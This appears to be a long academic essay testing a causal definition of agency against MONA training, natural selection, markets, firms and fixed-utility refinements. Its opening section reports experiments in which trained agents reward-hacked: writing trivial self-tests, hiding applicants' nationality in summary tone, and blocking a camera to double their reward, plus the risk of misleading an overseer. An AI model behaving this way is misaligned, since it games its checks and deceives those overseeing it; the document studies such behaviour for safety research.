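*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", deliberately uses an overseer who looks ahead. The agent chooses the action that maximises $r^I + r^A$ at the current step, where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. This is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a sequence of actions that its designers would not want.

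In the first of three experiments, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for writing tests that covered the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which passes reward for the code back to the test-writing step, taught the model to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for instance, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote code that returned the input unchanged. Under MONA, which used the same rewards but did not pass reward for the code back to the test-writing step, the model scored lower on its own tests and higher on independent ones.

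In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. The experimenters arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The model given ordinary training scored higher because it learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its performance.

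Farquhar and colleagues also prove, from an object-level diagram, that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state and reward but not later ones. The recommender shows where such a proof can mislead, and another version of the loan experiment confirms it. In this version, the approval for a summary depended on how well a separate, frozen model made the loan decision from it. The agent was as myopic as before, but it again learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, because what happened at the second step affected the approval that shaped its policy.

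In the extreme case, the overseer's approval of an action equals the total future reward that the best possible policy would go on to earn. An agent that maximises only its current reward then follows a policy that is optimal over the long run. The two-step choice with an accurate overseer is the simplest example. An experimenter who changed the later rewards and let the overseer recalculate would see the same adaptation as in an agent with $\gamma = 1$. If the experimenter froze the overseer's rule instead, only the far-sighted agent would still adapt.

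Myopic training also does not guarantee a myopic policy. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models trained to predict one token at a time still produce coherent paragraphs, and that a model might pursue long-term schemes that its training never directly encouraged. The agent can also gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly concedes, in its discussion of myopic training, that a very powerful agent could still exploit approval feedback.

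The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect twice the reward. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while a MONA agent with good approval didn't. Without approval, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, so the myopic agent's foresight came from the overseer. An agent that began by always blocking the camera stopped doing so when trained with MONA, which suggests that MONA removes the reward for cheating and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the trick.

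Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the released data for this grid. After ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time. With MONA, it cheated 0.0 per cent of the time and did the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Those MONA figures depend on approval computed from a policy already known to behave well. When Heath replaced it with approval learned from examples, the best run still showed no cheating but did the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have avoided cheating only because it hadn't yet learned to do much. Most of the new results also come from single runs.

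## Evolution and markets

When Krueger and colleagues replaced the worst of a population of short-sighted learners with copies of the best, the population adapted to delayed rewards that none of the learners was designed to pursue. In natural selection, similar copying happens without an engineer, because organisms that leave more offspring make up more of the next generation. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, observes that popular culture often treats evolution as something like an agent, a "mother nature" who chooses the best traits and discards the worst. People talk about markets in a similar way, since prices follow demand even where nobody in particular sets them. Most people would call both ways of speaking figurative, so if the adaptation criterion counts either evolution or markets as literal agents, it has a much larger false positive than the thermostat.

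### Selection in a population of moths

Suppose birds hunt moths that are either dark or light, and that moths inherit their colour. Dark moths survive to breed with probability 0.6 and light moths with probability 0.5. If 10 per cent of one generation is dark, the dark share of the next is

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.6}{0.1\times 0.6+0.9\times 0.5}=\frac{0.06}{0.51}\approx 0.118,$$

or about 11.8 per cent. Every generation multiplies the ratio of dark to light moths by 1.2, so dark moths are in the majority after 13 generations. Reversing the two survival rates reverses the trend, and the dark share falls from 10 to about 8.5 per cent in one generation. If survival doesn't depend on colour, the share stays at 10 per cent. Something like this happened in England, where dark peppered moths became common as soot blackened the trees in the nineteenth century and rare again as the air became cleaner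 in the twentieth.

The formal test can follow the repeated bandit in the appendix to *Discovering Agents*, with a generation in place of each pull. Let $D$ be the colour of a newly hatched moth and $S$ whether it survives to breed, with an arrow $D \to S$. The mechanism $\tilde S$ is the pair of survival rates, one for each colour. The mechanism $\tilde D$ is the proportion of hatchlings that are dark, and it plays the role of a policy. It belongs to the population, because no single moth changes colour.

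Since $S$ has no children, the first condition for a terminal edge requires only that the dark share respond to the survival rates, which it does. To check the second condition, we can make survival independent of colour and compare a setting where 30 per cent of all moths survive with one where 90 per cent do. In each setting, the dark and light populations shrink by the same factor, so the dark share doesn't respond. The edge $\tilde S \to \tilde D$ therefore appears to be terminal, and the algorithm labels colour a decision and survival its utility.

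Evolution meets the definition more easily than the controllers did. The solar inverter compared one moment with the next, so it responded to passing clouds as if they were effects of its own last step. Selection depends on how dark and light moths fare relative to each other at the same time and among the same birds, so a bad year reduces both. The one-bit controller also needed an engineer to supply a fixed fallback, whereas mutation provides one for the moths. Suppose one hatchling in a million has the opposite colour to its parents, in either direction. If colour makes no difference, a very large population ends up half dark and half light after some millions of generations, whatever its starting mix and however many moths survive. In a small population, chance also affects the mix, more so when fewer moths survive, so the second condition holds only approximately.

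The test also separates a trait that selection favours from a trait that accompanies it. For example, dark moths might usually carry a gene that protects them from a disease, and the model might include survival of the disease as a separate variable. An outbreak would then make dark moths more common even if colour had no effects, because the gene would still protect them. This response to the disease violates the second condition, so the algorithm doesn't treat resistance to disease as a goal of the colouring. The philosopher Elliott Sober drew a similar distinction in 1984, between selection *for* a property and selection *of* the things that happen to have it.

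### An "agentic decision by evolution"

Defenders of the definition have mostly accepted this result. In an online discussion of *Discovering Agents*, a reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, a co-author, replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, and so "reflects an agentic decision by evolution". He said the same about an ant's decision to fight, and compared both cases to the thermostat, whose agency comes from its designers.

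He was answering a comment, and the paper doesn't apply its test to evolution. But the idea also appears in *Agency from a causal perspective*, which Everitt co-wrote with MacDermott, Fox and others. It compares a human who feels cold and puts on a coat with a species that grows warmer fur over many generations. It treats both as adaptation, at different speeds, and suggests extending the framework with mechanism interventions at evolutionary timescales. It borrows Dennett's term "Darwinian" for agents that adapt by evolution.

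The wording of the original paper doesn't exclude evolution. Kenton and colleagues' example of a variable that is not a decision is one whose distribution is "set mechanistically by some natural process", which sounds like natural selection. But the example illustrates variables that respond for no downstream reason, and the moths' colouring responds to survival, which is downstream. The correctness theorem doesn't settle the matter either, because it assumes that only decisions adapt in the terminal way.

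The argument against calling the controller an agent also applies to evolution. A full account of the moths includes hatching, inheritance and predation by birds, but no beliefs or plans. Nothing in the process considers what would happen if more moths were dark, and the only record of past results is the living population. A defender can again reply that "agent" means only a source of goal-directed influence, but that requires evolution to have a goal, and it is unusually hard to say what that goal is.

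### What evolution would be optimising

Biologists use the word fitness for the expected number of offspring that an organism leaves, or, in the moth example, its chance of surviving to breed. Average fitness is the obvious candidate for evolution's goal. In 1930 the geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, and in the simplest case it supports this candidate. If each type breeds true and has a fixed fitness $w$, the change in average fitness $\bar w$ over one generation is

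$$\Delta\bar w=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w}.$$

A variance is never negative, so average fitness never falls. Among the moths, the variance in survival is $0.1\times 0.9\times(0.6-0.5)^2=0.0009$. Dividing this by the average survival of 0.51 gives a predicted rise of about 0.0018, which matches the actual rise from 0.51 to about 0.5118.

The result changes when an organism's fitness depends on what the others do. Suppose that organisms meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs are numbers of offspring. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. If a proportion $x$ of the population cooperates, cooperators average $3x$ offspring and defectors average $1+4x$. Defectors always do better, so their share grows. The average over the whole population is

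$$\bar w = 1+3x-x^2,$$

which falls as cooperation declines.

| Share that cooperates | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
| 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 1.40 | 1.29 |
| 0% | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In a population of cooperators, each individual has 3 offspring on average. If one in a hundred starts to defect, after 13 generations selection alone has reduced cooperators to less than 1 per cent of the population and average fitness from 3 offspring to close to 1.

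Fisher's theorem still holds here, because it concerns only part of the change in average fitness, as the population geneticist George Price explained in 1972. In the row where 90 per cent cooperate, about 84 per cent do so one generation later. If cooperators still had 2.7 offspring each and defectors 4.6, the average would have risen from 2.89 to about 3.00, which is exactly the increase Fisher's formula gives. But everyone now meets more defectors, which lowers the average by about 0.19, to about 2.82. Fisher counted such losses as a deterioration of the environment, in which he included the other members of the population.

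The adaptation test doesn't show whether an evolving population is one optimiser or many. The population's mix of moves responds to the payoffs, and it stops responding if offspring no longer depend on anyone's move, so the algorithm labels offspring a utility. An analyst who concluded that evolution is a single agent trying to produce offspring would predict that a population of cooperators would keep cooperating. To predict correctly, the analyst has to treat each lineage as a separate optimiser pursuing its own offspring, with no optimiser at the level of the population.

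Evolution does not always maximise some other quantity either. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each type competes for mates in its own way. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that each type does well when a particular other type is common, as in rock-paper-scissors, and that the most common type changes in a cycle lasting several years. If the population returns to its original mix, any quantity that depends only on the mix must also return to its original value, so it cannot have risen throughout the cycle. If a definition of agents required one fixed utility, it would be hard to identify one here.

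The biologist Alan Grafen has defended a more careful version of the idea that selection produces maximisers. His "formal Darwinism" project describes an optimisation problem in which an organism chooses what to do, given what it can detect, to maximise its fitness. He proves links between solutions to this problem and changes in gene frequencies. For example, if every organism solves its problem, selection is expected to change no gene frequency, and no alternative behaviour the model allows could spread. The converse also holds. However, the maximiser in Grafen's work is the organism, and the theorems don't show that evolution is an agent.

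The philosopher Samir Okasha has criticised both ideas. He and Cédric Paternotte argued in 2014 that Grafen's links don't quite justify the assumption that selection leads organisms to behave in ways that suit their circumstances, because the links hold even when genetics severely restricts what can evolve. They left open whether the links could extend to games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

Sickle-cell disease shows how genetics can keep selection from maximising average fitness. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant do better than people with none, and people with two copies become seriously ill. If their fitnesses are 1 with one copy, 0.9 with none and 0.2 with two, selection reaches an equilibrium where the variant makes up one in nine copies of the gene. About 1.2 per cent of children are born with two copies of the variant, and average fitness is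 about 0.91. A designer would give everyone exactly one copy and achieve an average of 1, but parents who each have one copy can't ensure that every child inherits exactly one.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha distinguishes treating an organism as an agent from treating natural selection as one. He thinks it is reasonable to treat an organism as an agent when its traits work together towards a single purpose, usually fitness. Treating selection as an agent is harder to justify, because selection reliably produces well-adapted organisms only under restrictive assumptions. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, notes that the book covers several notions of agency, including goal-directedness, behavioural flexibility and adaptedness. The moths show that something can meet one of these notions without meeting the others. A dark moth on a sooty tree is well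 adapted even though it can't change its colour. The population can change, but its members have no shared purpose.

The adaptation criterion doesn't require success, so being a poor optimiser doesn't disqualify evolution as an agent. People also adapt badly and end up in prisoner's dilemmas, but we can usually say what each person wanted and explain the bad outcome by there being two of them. Explaining evolution's bad outcomes in the same way means treating it as many agents instead of one. Evolution therefore remains a false positive in the moth model, where it passes the test, and in the dilemma the label "utility" is also misleading.

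### The price that clears a market

Suppose buyers in a market want $100-p$ units of a good when the price is $p$, and sellers offer $p$ units. The quantities match at a price of 50. If demand rises to $120-p$, they match at 60. The price changed because buyers react to it differently, so the market has adapted on a loose reading of the one-sentence definition.

Kenton and colleagues don't run their test on markets, so what follows is a new derivation from their definitions and not one of their results. It needs an account of how the price moves. A common simple one is that the price rises when buyers want more than sellers offer, and falls when they want less. Let $P$ be the day's price, $Q$ the quantity that buyers want and $S$ the quantity that sellers offer, with arrows $P \to Q$ and $P \to S$. Each day the price moves by a quarter of the excess demand:

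$$p_{n+1}=p_n+\tfrac14\,(Q_n-S_n).$$

When demand rises to $120-p$, it exceeds supply by 20 units at the old price of 50. The price rises to 55, then 57.5, then 58.75, and eventually settles at 60. As in the mouse example, the mechanism $\tilde P$ is where the price settles after many rounds.

The first condition for a terminal edge from $\tilde Q$ to $\tilde P$ holds, since $Q$ has no children within the day and the settled price responds to demand. Testing the second condition requires buyers and sellers to ignore the price, as they would if they traded by quota. If buyers want 70 units and sellers offer 50, the price rises by 5 every day until it reaches whatever ceiling the model allows. If buyers want only 30, it falls by 5 every day until it reaches zero. The price still responds to demand when it no longer affects anything, so the second condition fails, the edge isn't terminal, and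 the market price isn't a decision.

Suppose a single firm sells a good that costs it nothing to make, and sets the price to maximize profit. When demand is $100-p$, its profit is $p(100-p)$, which is highest at a price of 50. When demand rises to $120-p$, the best price is 60. The firm and the market make the same change in response to the same shift in demand, and only an experiment that removes the effects of the price can reveal the difference between them.

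| | Market price | Firm's price |
|---|---|---|
| Demand is $100-p$ | 50 | 50 |
| Demand is $120-p$ | 60 | 60 |
| Price has no effects, buyers want 70 | rises to the ceiling | stays at its default |
| Price has no effects, buyers want 30 | falls to zero | stays at its default |

To remove all effects of the firm's price, the experimenter has to fix the firm's profit as well as its sales, for example by having the government pay the firm a flat fee. The firm then has no reason to prefer one price to another, and if it breaks ties in a fixed way, it charges the same price regardless of demand. When the model includes profit, the edge from profit's mechanism to the firm's policy is terminal. If demand is $100-p$, a new cost of 20 per unit would raise the best price from 50 to 60, but it would give a firm on a flat fee no reason to change its price. The algorithm correctly labels the price a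 decision, profit a utility and sales a chance variable.

The market fails to meet the definition for the same reason as Nussbaum's controller and the eroding rock. Its price rule responds to excess demand but does not depend on whether raising the price would reduce the excess. Ordinary markets are therefore not a counterexample, at least if their prices move this way.

A market could be designed to be a false positive. In one such exchange, traders state in advance how much they would buy or sell at every price. A computer announces the price at which total purchases equal total sales, or 50 if there is no such price or more than one. Demands of $100-p$ and $120-p$ again give prices of 50 and 60. If all the traders ignore the price, the totals match at every price or at none, so the computer always announces 50. Both conditions hold exactly. Like the one-bit controller, this exchange meets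 the criterion with a little arithmetic and a fixed fallback. Whether the criterion avoids false positives therefore depends on details of the trading rules that seem irrelevant to agency.

Economists might suggest that a market aims at total surplus, the value of the goods to buyers minus the cost to sellers. In the original example, trading $q$ units produces a surplus of $100q-q^2$, which is greatest at 50 units, the amount the market trades. But suppose that each unit also causes 40 worth of pollution for people who live nearby. The surplus is now $60q-q^2$, which is greatest at 30 units, yet the price stays at 50 and people still trade 50 units, even if everyone knows about the pollution. This is because the price responds to what the traders want to do, while the surplus also depends on the harm to people nearby.

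### Traders without aims

A market can allocate goods efficiently even if none of its traders is trying to. Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the human traders in market experiments with "zero-intelligence" programs that made random bids and offers. The programs neither sought profit nor learned from earlier trades. In one version, a budget constraint stopped buyers from paying more than the good was worth to them and sellers from accepting less than it cost them. This constraint was enough to raise the traders' combined gains close to 100 per cent of the maximum possible.

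A simple example shows how the constraint can usually get an item to the buyer who values it more, as people would have done by judging what to bid. A seller has one item that cost her 20. One buyer values it at 80 and another at 40, so the greatest possible gain is 60. In each round the seller draws an asking price at random between 20 and 100, and each buyer draws a bid between zero and his own value. The higher bidder gets the item if he has bid at least the asking price, and otherwise everyone draws again. The buyer who values the item more gets it about 91 per cent of the time, and the average gain is about 94 per cent of the maximum. If both buyers instead draw bids between zero and 100, each is equally likely to get the item, and the average gain drops to 67 per cent of the maximum.

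Later economists disputed some of the lessons. One group found that prices in such simulations don't converge by any reasonable measure, and argued that the budget constraint is an unnatural restriction and not part of the market's own rules. Another found that the high efficiency depends on an easily missed rule that cancelled all outstanding bids and offers after every trade, so the programs had to draw new ones very often. Later simulations showed that the programs can do well without cancelling everything, but the designer has to choose how often they redraw. So the original result doesn't show that any market will work well with random traders.

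A market's successes are poor evidence that the market or its members are agents. A buyer program that values a good at 80 draws its bids from the same range whether sellers are generous or stubborn, so it doesn't adapt to the effects of bidding. If buyers' values rise, the programs bid more and pay more on average, but they would bid more even if their bids had no effect on who got the goods. The resulting price also fails the second condition, as it does when excess demand drives it.

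### The tastes of a crowd

Even if a market passed the test, one might not be able to attribute a consistent goal to it. Suppose Ann and Ben, whose tastes don't change, each have 12 coins to spend on apples and pears. Ann wants six apples first, then as many pears as possible. Ben wants six pears first, then as many apples as possible.

| | Apples 2, pears 1 | Apples 1, pears 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann buys | 6 apples | 6 apples, 3 pears |
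| Ben buys | 3 apples, 6 pears | 6 pears |
| Together | 9 apples, 6 pears | 6 apples, 9 pears |

If the bottom row were the shopping of one person with 24 coins, that person would be buying 9 apples and 6 pears when apples are expensive, although 6 apples and 9 pears would cost only 21 coins. When pears are expensive, the same shopper would be buying 6 apples and 9 pears, although 9 apples and 6 pears would cost only 21. No one with fixed tastes who always prefers a bit more fruit would choose like this. The pattern arises because the price change moves spending power from Ben to Ann. When pears are cheap, Ben has coins left after buying his six, and he spends them on apples. When apples are cheap, Ann has coins left, and she spends them on pears.

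Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the early 1970s that utility maximisation by individual consumers places almost no restrictions on their total demand. Let $z(p)$ be a list of how much more of each good people want to buy than to sell at prices $p$. If consumers maximise their own utilities, then under standard assumptions $z$ changes continuously with prices, stays the same if all prices double, and satisfies $p\cdot z(p)=0$, meaning that the total value of the excess demands is zero. The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem states that for any function with these properties, there is an economy of utility-maximising consumers whose total excess demand equals that function, as long as no price gets too close to zero.

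The theorem concerns what is possible when the theorist can choose everyone's tastes and possessions freely. It doesn't prove that real crowds behave so erratically. If everyone would spend an extra coin in the same way, moving coins between people wouldn't change what the crowd buys in total, and economists could treat the crowd as a single consumer. But they would have to show that a particular crowd spends this way, because its members' rationality doesn't guarantee it.

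The adaptation criterion as it stands doesn't require consistent goals, so the theorem is not a counterexample to it. The theorem does undermine one argument for calling markets agents, that they must inherit a purpose from the purposeful people in them.

### Firms, teams and governments

None of this shows that groups can't be agents. The first example of an agent in *Discovering Agents* is the firm that adjusts its price, and MacDermott and colleagues include football teams and governments in their list of agents.

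The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give the best-known argument for this view in *Group Agency* (2011). They hold that an agent has representations of how things are and motivations about how things should be, and can act on both. They argue that a group can meet these conditions in a way that doesn't reduce to its members' opinions. Suppose three directors agree that the firm should raise its price only if its costs will rise and its customers will stay.

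| | Will costs rise? | Will customers stay? | Raise the price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Director 2 | yes | no | no |
| Director 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for raising the price and rejects the conclusion. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure that treats all directors alike and all questions alike can always avoid this. To act on consistent views, a firm has to use a different procedure, such as voting on the two reasons and accepting whatever follows. It then raises the price even though two of its three directors oppose the increase. List and Pettit conclude that the firm has a view of its own, although that view comes from its directors' votes.

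The formal test can support them. If customers become more sensitive to price, the directors' answers change and so does the firm's price. If the price had no effect on profit or anything else, they would have no reason to change it. The test may also identify one agent where a more detailed model would contain several. Kenton and colleagues give an example in which both descriptions are right. In some reinforcement learning systems, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model contains two agents, because the actor follows the critic's estimates while the critic tries to make them accurate. A coarser model, which leaves out the estimates, contains one agent that pursues reward. Similarly, one can model the directors separately or the firm as a whole.

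This also makes it seem less of a problem that the procedure merges a human and a robot with a shared utility into one agent. It may be right to count a football team that is trying to win as one agent, though it may also be right to count the players as separate agents.

List and Pettit's conditions also give a reason, independent of the adaptation test, for treating groups differently. The firm has a procedure for reconciling its directors' votes when they conflict. Ann and Ben have no such procedure and don't need one, because each can shop without asking what they want together. The moths have no views to reconcile. The adaptation test classifies the firm and the moth population the same way, but by List and Pettit's standard the firm is an agent and the population isn't, because nothing in the population represents the birds or the trees.

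## Requiring adaptation toward one fixed utility

List and Pettit's firm has a procedure that keeps its aims consistent, but the adaptation criterion doesn't require one. It only asks for two environments in which the system follows different policies. If $\pi_e$ is the policy that the system settles on in environment $e$, and $E$ is the class of environments the experimenter can create, the system must satisfy

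$$\pi_e \neq \pi_{e'} \quad \text{for some } e, e' \in E.$$

The definition requires only sensitivity, meaning that a system's policy changes when its actions have different effects. The two conditions for a terminal edge restrict which changes count, but they allow the policy to change in any direction, sensible or not.

The fixed-utility refinement adds a direction. It requires a single utility function over outcomes, with lowest value 0 and highest value 1, for which the system does nearly as well as possible everywhere:

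$$\max_{\pi} V_e(\pi) - V_e(\pi_e) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } e \in E.$$

Here $V_e(\pi)$ is the expected utility of policy $\pi$ in environment $e$. The left-hand side is the system's regret, and $\delta$ is a bound fixed in advance. Utility is scaled from 0 to 1 because otherwise anyone could shrink the regret by dividing the utility by a million. The utility must be the same in every environment, since almost any behaviour would meet the bound if each environment could have its own utility.

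Low average regret doesn't show that a policy pursues the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy can earn nearly the highest average reward while pursuing a proxy, a goal that usually coincides with the intended one, if situations where the two goals differ are rare in training. If these situations make up 2 per cent of the total and regret ranges from 0 to 1, failing completely in them adds only 0.02 to the policy's average regret, but its worst-case regret is 1.

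### What the original assumptions already contain

Much of this is already in *Discovering Agents*. Kenton and colleagues assume optimal play there, which is the refinement with $\delta = 0$.

The term "utility mechanism" can obscure this, because it suggests that an experimenter who changes $\tilde U$ changes what the mouse wants. In the mouse example, $\tilde U$ is the location of the cheese. When the cheese moves, the mouse still gets 1 for cheese and 0 for none, so it now prefers the left square and goes there.

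Kenton and colleagues assume optimal play only to prove their theorem, and their algorithms never check for it. The refinement requires an experimenter to test this assumption, and relaxes it from optimal play to play within $\delta$ of optimal.

### A device with no consistent goal

Suppose a device replaces the mouse, and the model contains only the device's move $D$ and position $X$. The device moves right when $p = 0.9$ and left when $p = 0.7$. When its move has no effect on its position, it always moves right. Both conditions for a terminal edge hold, so the algorithm labels the move a decision and the position its utility.

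Let $a$ be the utility of ending up on the right and $b$ the utility of ending up on the left. The value of moving right minus the value of moving left is

$$(2p-1)(a-b),$$

which is $0.8(a-b)$ in the first environment and $0.4(a-b)$ in the second. These have the same sign, so the same move is better in both environments unless $a = b$. No non-constant utility over position explains the device. The closest candidate is a preference for the right, under which the device has a regret of 0 when $p = 0.9$ and 0.4 when $p = 0.7$. Any bound below 0.4 excludes it.

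The same bound excludes frozen policies if the class of environments is varied enough. For example, when the class also includes an environment with $p = 0.1$, a system that follows one policy throughout has a regret of at least 0.4 for $p = 0.9$ or for $p = 0.1$, even if it chooses by tossing a coin. Low regret across a varied enough class therefore implies sensitivity and, according to theorems on general agents, a model of the world.

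The device's behaviour can fit one fixed utility if the model also records whether the device slipped. Give it a utility of 1 for walking to the right, −5 for sliding to the left and 0 for anything else, as if the left-hand square held a pit that was dangerous only to something sliding into it. (Rescaling these numbers to run from 0 to 1 wouldn't change which move is best.) Moving right then has an expected utility of $p - 5(1-p) = 6p - 5$, and moving left has an expected utility of 0. Right is better when $p = 0.9$ and left is better when $p = 0.7$, which matches what the device does.

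This explanation can be tested, because it predicts that the device will switch when $p$ passes five sixths. More generally, if utility depends only on position and slipping, the difference in expected utility between the two moves is linear in $p$, so it changes sign at most once. No such utility would explain a device that moved right at 0.9, left at 0.7 and right again at 0.6.

### How the demand becomes empty

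The device's position and whether it slipped together show which move it made, so the rescued explanation is close to letting utility depend on the act. The table shows what each choice allows if the system must have no regret.

| Utility may depend on | Policies it can explain as $p$ varies |
|---|---|
| Position | one move above $p = 0.5$, the other below |
| Position and slipping | at most one change of move, at any $p$ |
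| The move itself | the same move everywhere |
| The move and the environment | every policy |
| Nothing (a constant) | every policy |

The fourth row uses a utility that is 1 for whatever the system does in each environment and 0 for everything else. MacDermott and colleagues' two remedies for this problem also apply here. Leaving the system's actions out of the utility blocks it, and penalising complicated utilities blocks it to a degree.

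The requirement can also be trivial to meet when the utility is neither constant nor about the act. Ann and Ben together bought a different basket of fruit at each of the two sets of prices. If those two baskets have utility 1 and all others have utility 0, the crowd has no regret in either case. Any system that always brings about one of a few outcomes will likewise have no regret if those outcomes are assigned utility 1 and all others 0.

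A defender's best reply is to ask for predictions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Amin and Singh that an experimenter who can design the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal, provided that the agent acts optimally and generalises perfectly. An experimenter can therefore fit the utility in some environments and test it in others. The pit explanation predicts what the device will do when $p = 0.8$, whereas a utility defined as "whatever it does here" gives no prediction for an environment where nobody has watched the device.

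### The earlier cases

The one-bit controller passes the refined test. Its utility falls as the room's temperature moves away from 20 degrees, and it switches the unit on at suitable times under both wirings. It fails only in a wider class of environments. For example, if the unit heats the room by 3 degrees at a time, switching it on at 19 degrees leaves the room 2 degrees too warm, whereas leaving it off would have left the room only 1 degree too cold. But it would be odd to conclude from this that the controller isn't an agent.

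The history table also passes, so the refinement doesn't help anyone who regards the table as a false positive. On the tenth pull, the table picks the worse arm 7 per cent of the time, at a cost of 0.5 coins each time, for an expected regret of 0.035 coins. For other payout rates, its expected regret on that pull never exceeds about 0.06 coins.

Under natural selection, the moth population settles on whichever colour survives better, apart from a few mutants, so a utility function that values survival fits it well. The population playing the prisoner's dilemma ends up averaging 1 offspring each when 3 were possible, which is a regret of 0.4 on a scale where 5 offspring count as 1. A utility function that favours fewer offspring doesn't fit either, because selection raises the average under other payoffs. The refinement therefore counts the moth population as an agent and excludes the other,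 although neither seems more like an agent.

The sickle-cell case shows that regret also depends on which alternatives count as available. Selection reaches the gene frequency with the highest average fitness, about 0.91, so regret is zero if only gene frequencies count. If giving every child exactly one copy of the variant also counts, the regret is 0.09.

Low regret could also replace the second condition for a terminal edge. The Q-learner and Nussbaum's controller failed that condition because their policies varied in settings where their actions made no difference. No policy has any regret there, so both would pass. But the ordinary market price would also pass, given a utility for matching demand to supply, as long as demand falls when the price rises. To exclude it, the experimenter has to include buyers who want to buy much more at higher prices. The price would then move away from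 the point where supply and demand balance, much as the ordinary thermostat cools a cold room after someone rewires the heater.

Requiring a fixed utility doesn't help with the committed agents, because an added requirement can exclude systems wrongly counted as agents but can't include systems that the original definition already excludes. The absolutist who values honest choice for its own sake also fails the new requirement, unless a defender allows utilities over acts, which makes the requirement trivial.

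The refinement improves on the original definition's treatment of myopic systems, which didn't distinguish a discount factor of 0.05 from one of 0.99. The fixed utility must also weight immediate and later reward correctly. A system with a factor of 0.05 takes 1 now instead of 10 later, which would be a large mistake if both rewards counted equally, so only a utility that gives later reward a low weight fits the system.

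### People who change their minds or choose badly

The refinement has trouble mainly with human beings. A woman might choose to live in the city if she had grown up in the city, and in the country if she had grown up in the country. She isn't indifferent in either case. No fixed utility over places explains both choices, but a fixed utility for living somewhere familiar does. This seems a fair description of her, but the theorist found it in the same way as the pit, by looking for outcomes that would make the behaviour consistent. Some changes of preference, such as losing one's faith or ceasing to enjoy chess, have no such description, and it would be strange to say that someone who had gone through one had never been an agent.

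Some well-known inconsistencies cost less than one might expect. In a problem due to the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. For both pairs, the option with less money at stake beats the other by

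$$0.11\,u(1) - 0.10\,u(5) - 0.01\,u(0),$$

where $u(1)$ is the utility of one million, so no utility makes both preferences strict. But if nothing is worth 0, one million 10/11 and five million 1, both pairs are ties and these people have no regret at all.

Incompetent agents are harder to accommodate. A beginner who wants to win at chess has a large regret compared with perfect play. A mouse that wants to be on the right but goes the wrong way half the time has a regret of 0.4 when $p = 0.9$, which is also the erratic device's worst regret. Any bound on regret loose enough to include the mouse also includes the device, because a system can lose the same amount through lack of skill or lack of a goal.

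### Scoring a goal by its predictions

Low regret shows only that a system's behavior is consistent with a utility. The utility that assigns equal value to Ann and Ben's two baskets is consistent with choosing either one whenever both are affordable, so it predicts very little. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the measure by MacDermott and colleagues that gave the cheese-seeking mouse 0.19, instead scores a utility by how well it predicts the system's behavior.

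To get predictions from a utility, they consider every level of expected utility that the system could achieve. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect. With a single decision $D$ and an observation $s$, these policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]\big)}{\sum_{d'} \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]\big)}.$$

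The number $\beta$ represents competence. At 0 the policy is random, and as $\beta$ grows the policy comes to choose only the best action. The score of the actual policy $\pi$ is the improvement over random guessing at the best $\beta$, where $n$ is the number of options:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid s) - \log \tfrac1n\right].$$

The mouse that scored 0.19 goes the right way four times out of five. If it gets 1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best $\beta$ is $\log 2$, because then $e^{2\beta} = 4$ and the predicted odds are also four to one. The average log probability is −0.50, which is 0.19 higher than the −0.69 for a coin toss. For a mouse that always reaches the cheese, the prediction can be certain, and the score is the full 0.69.

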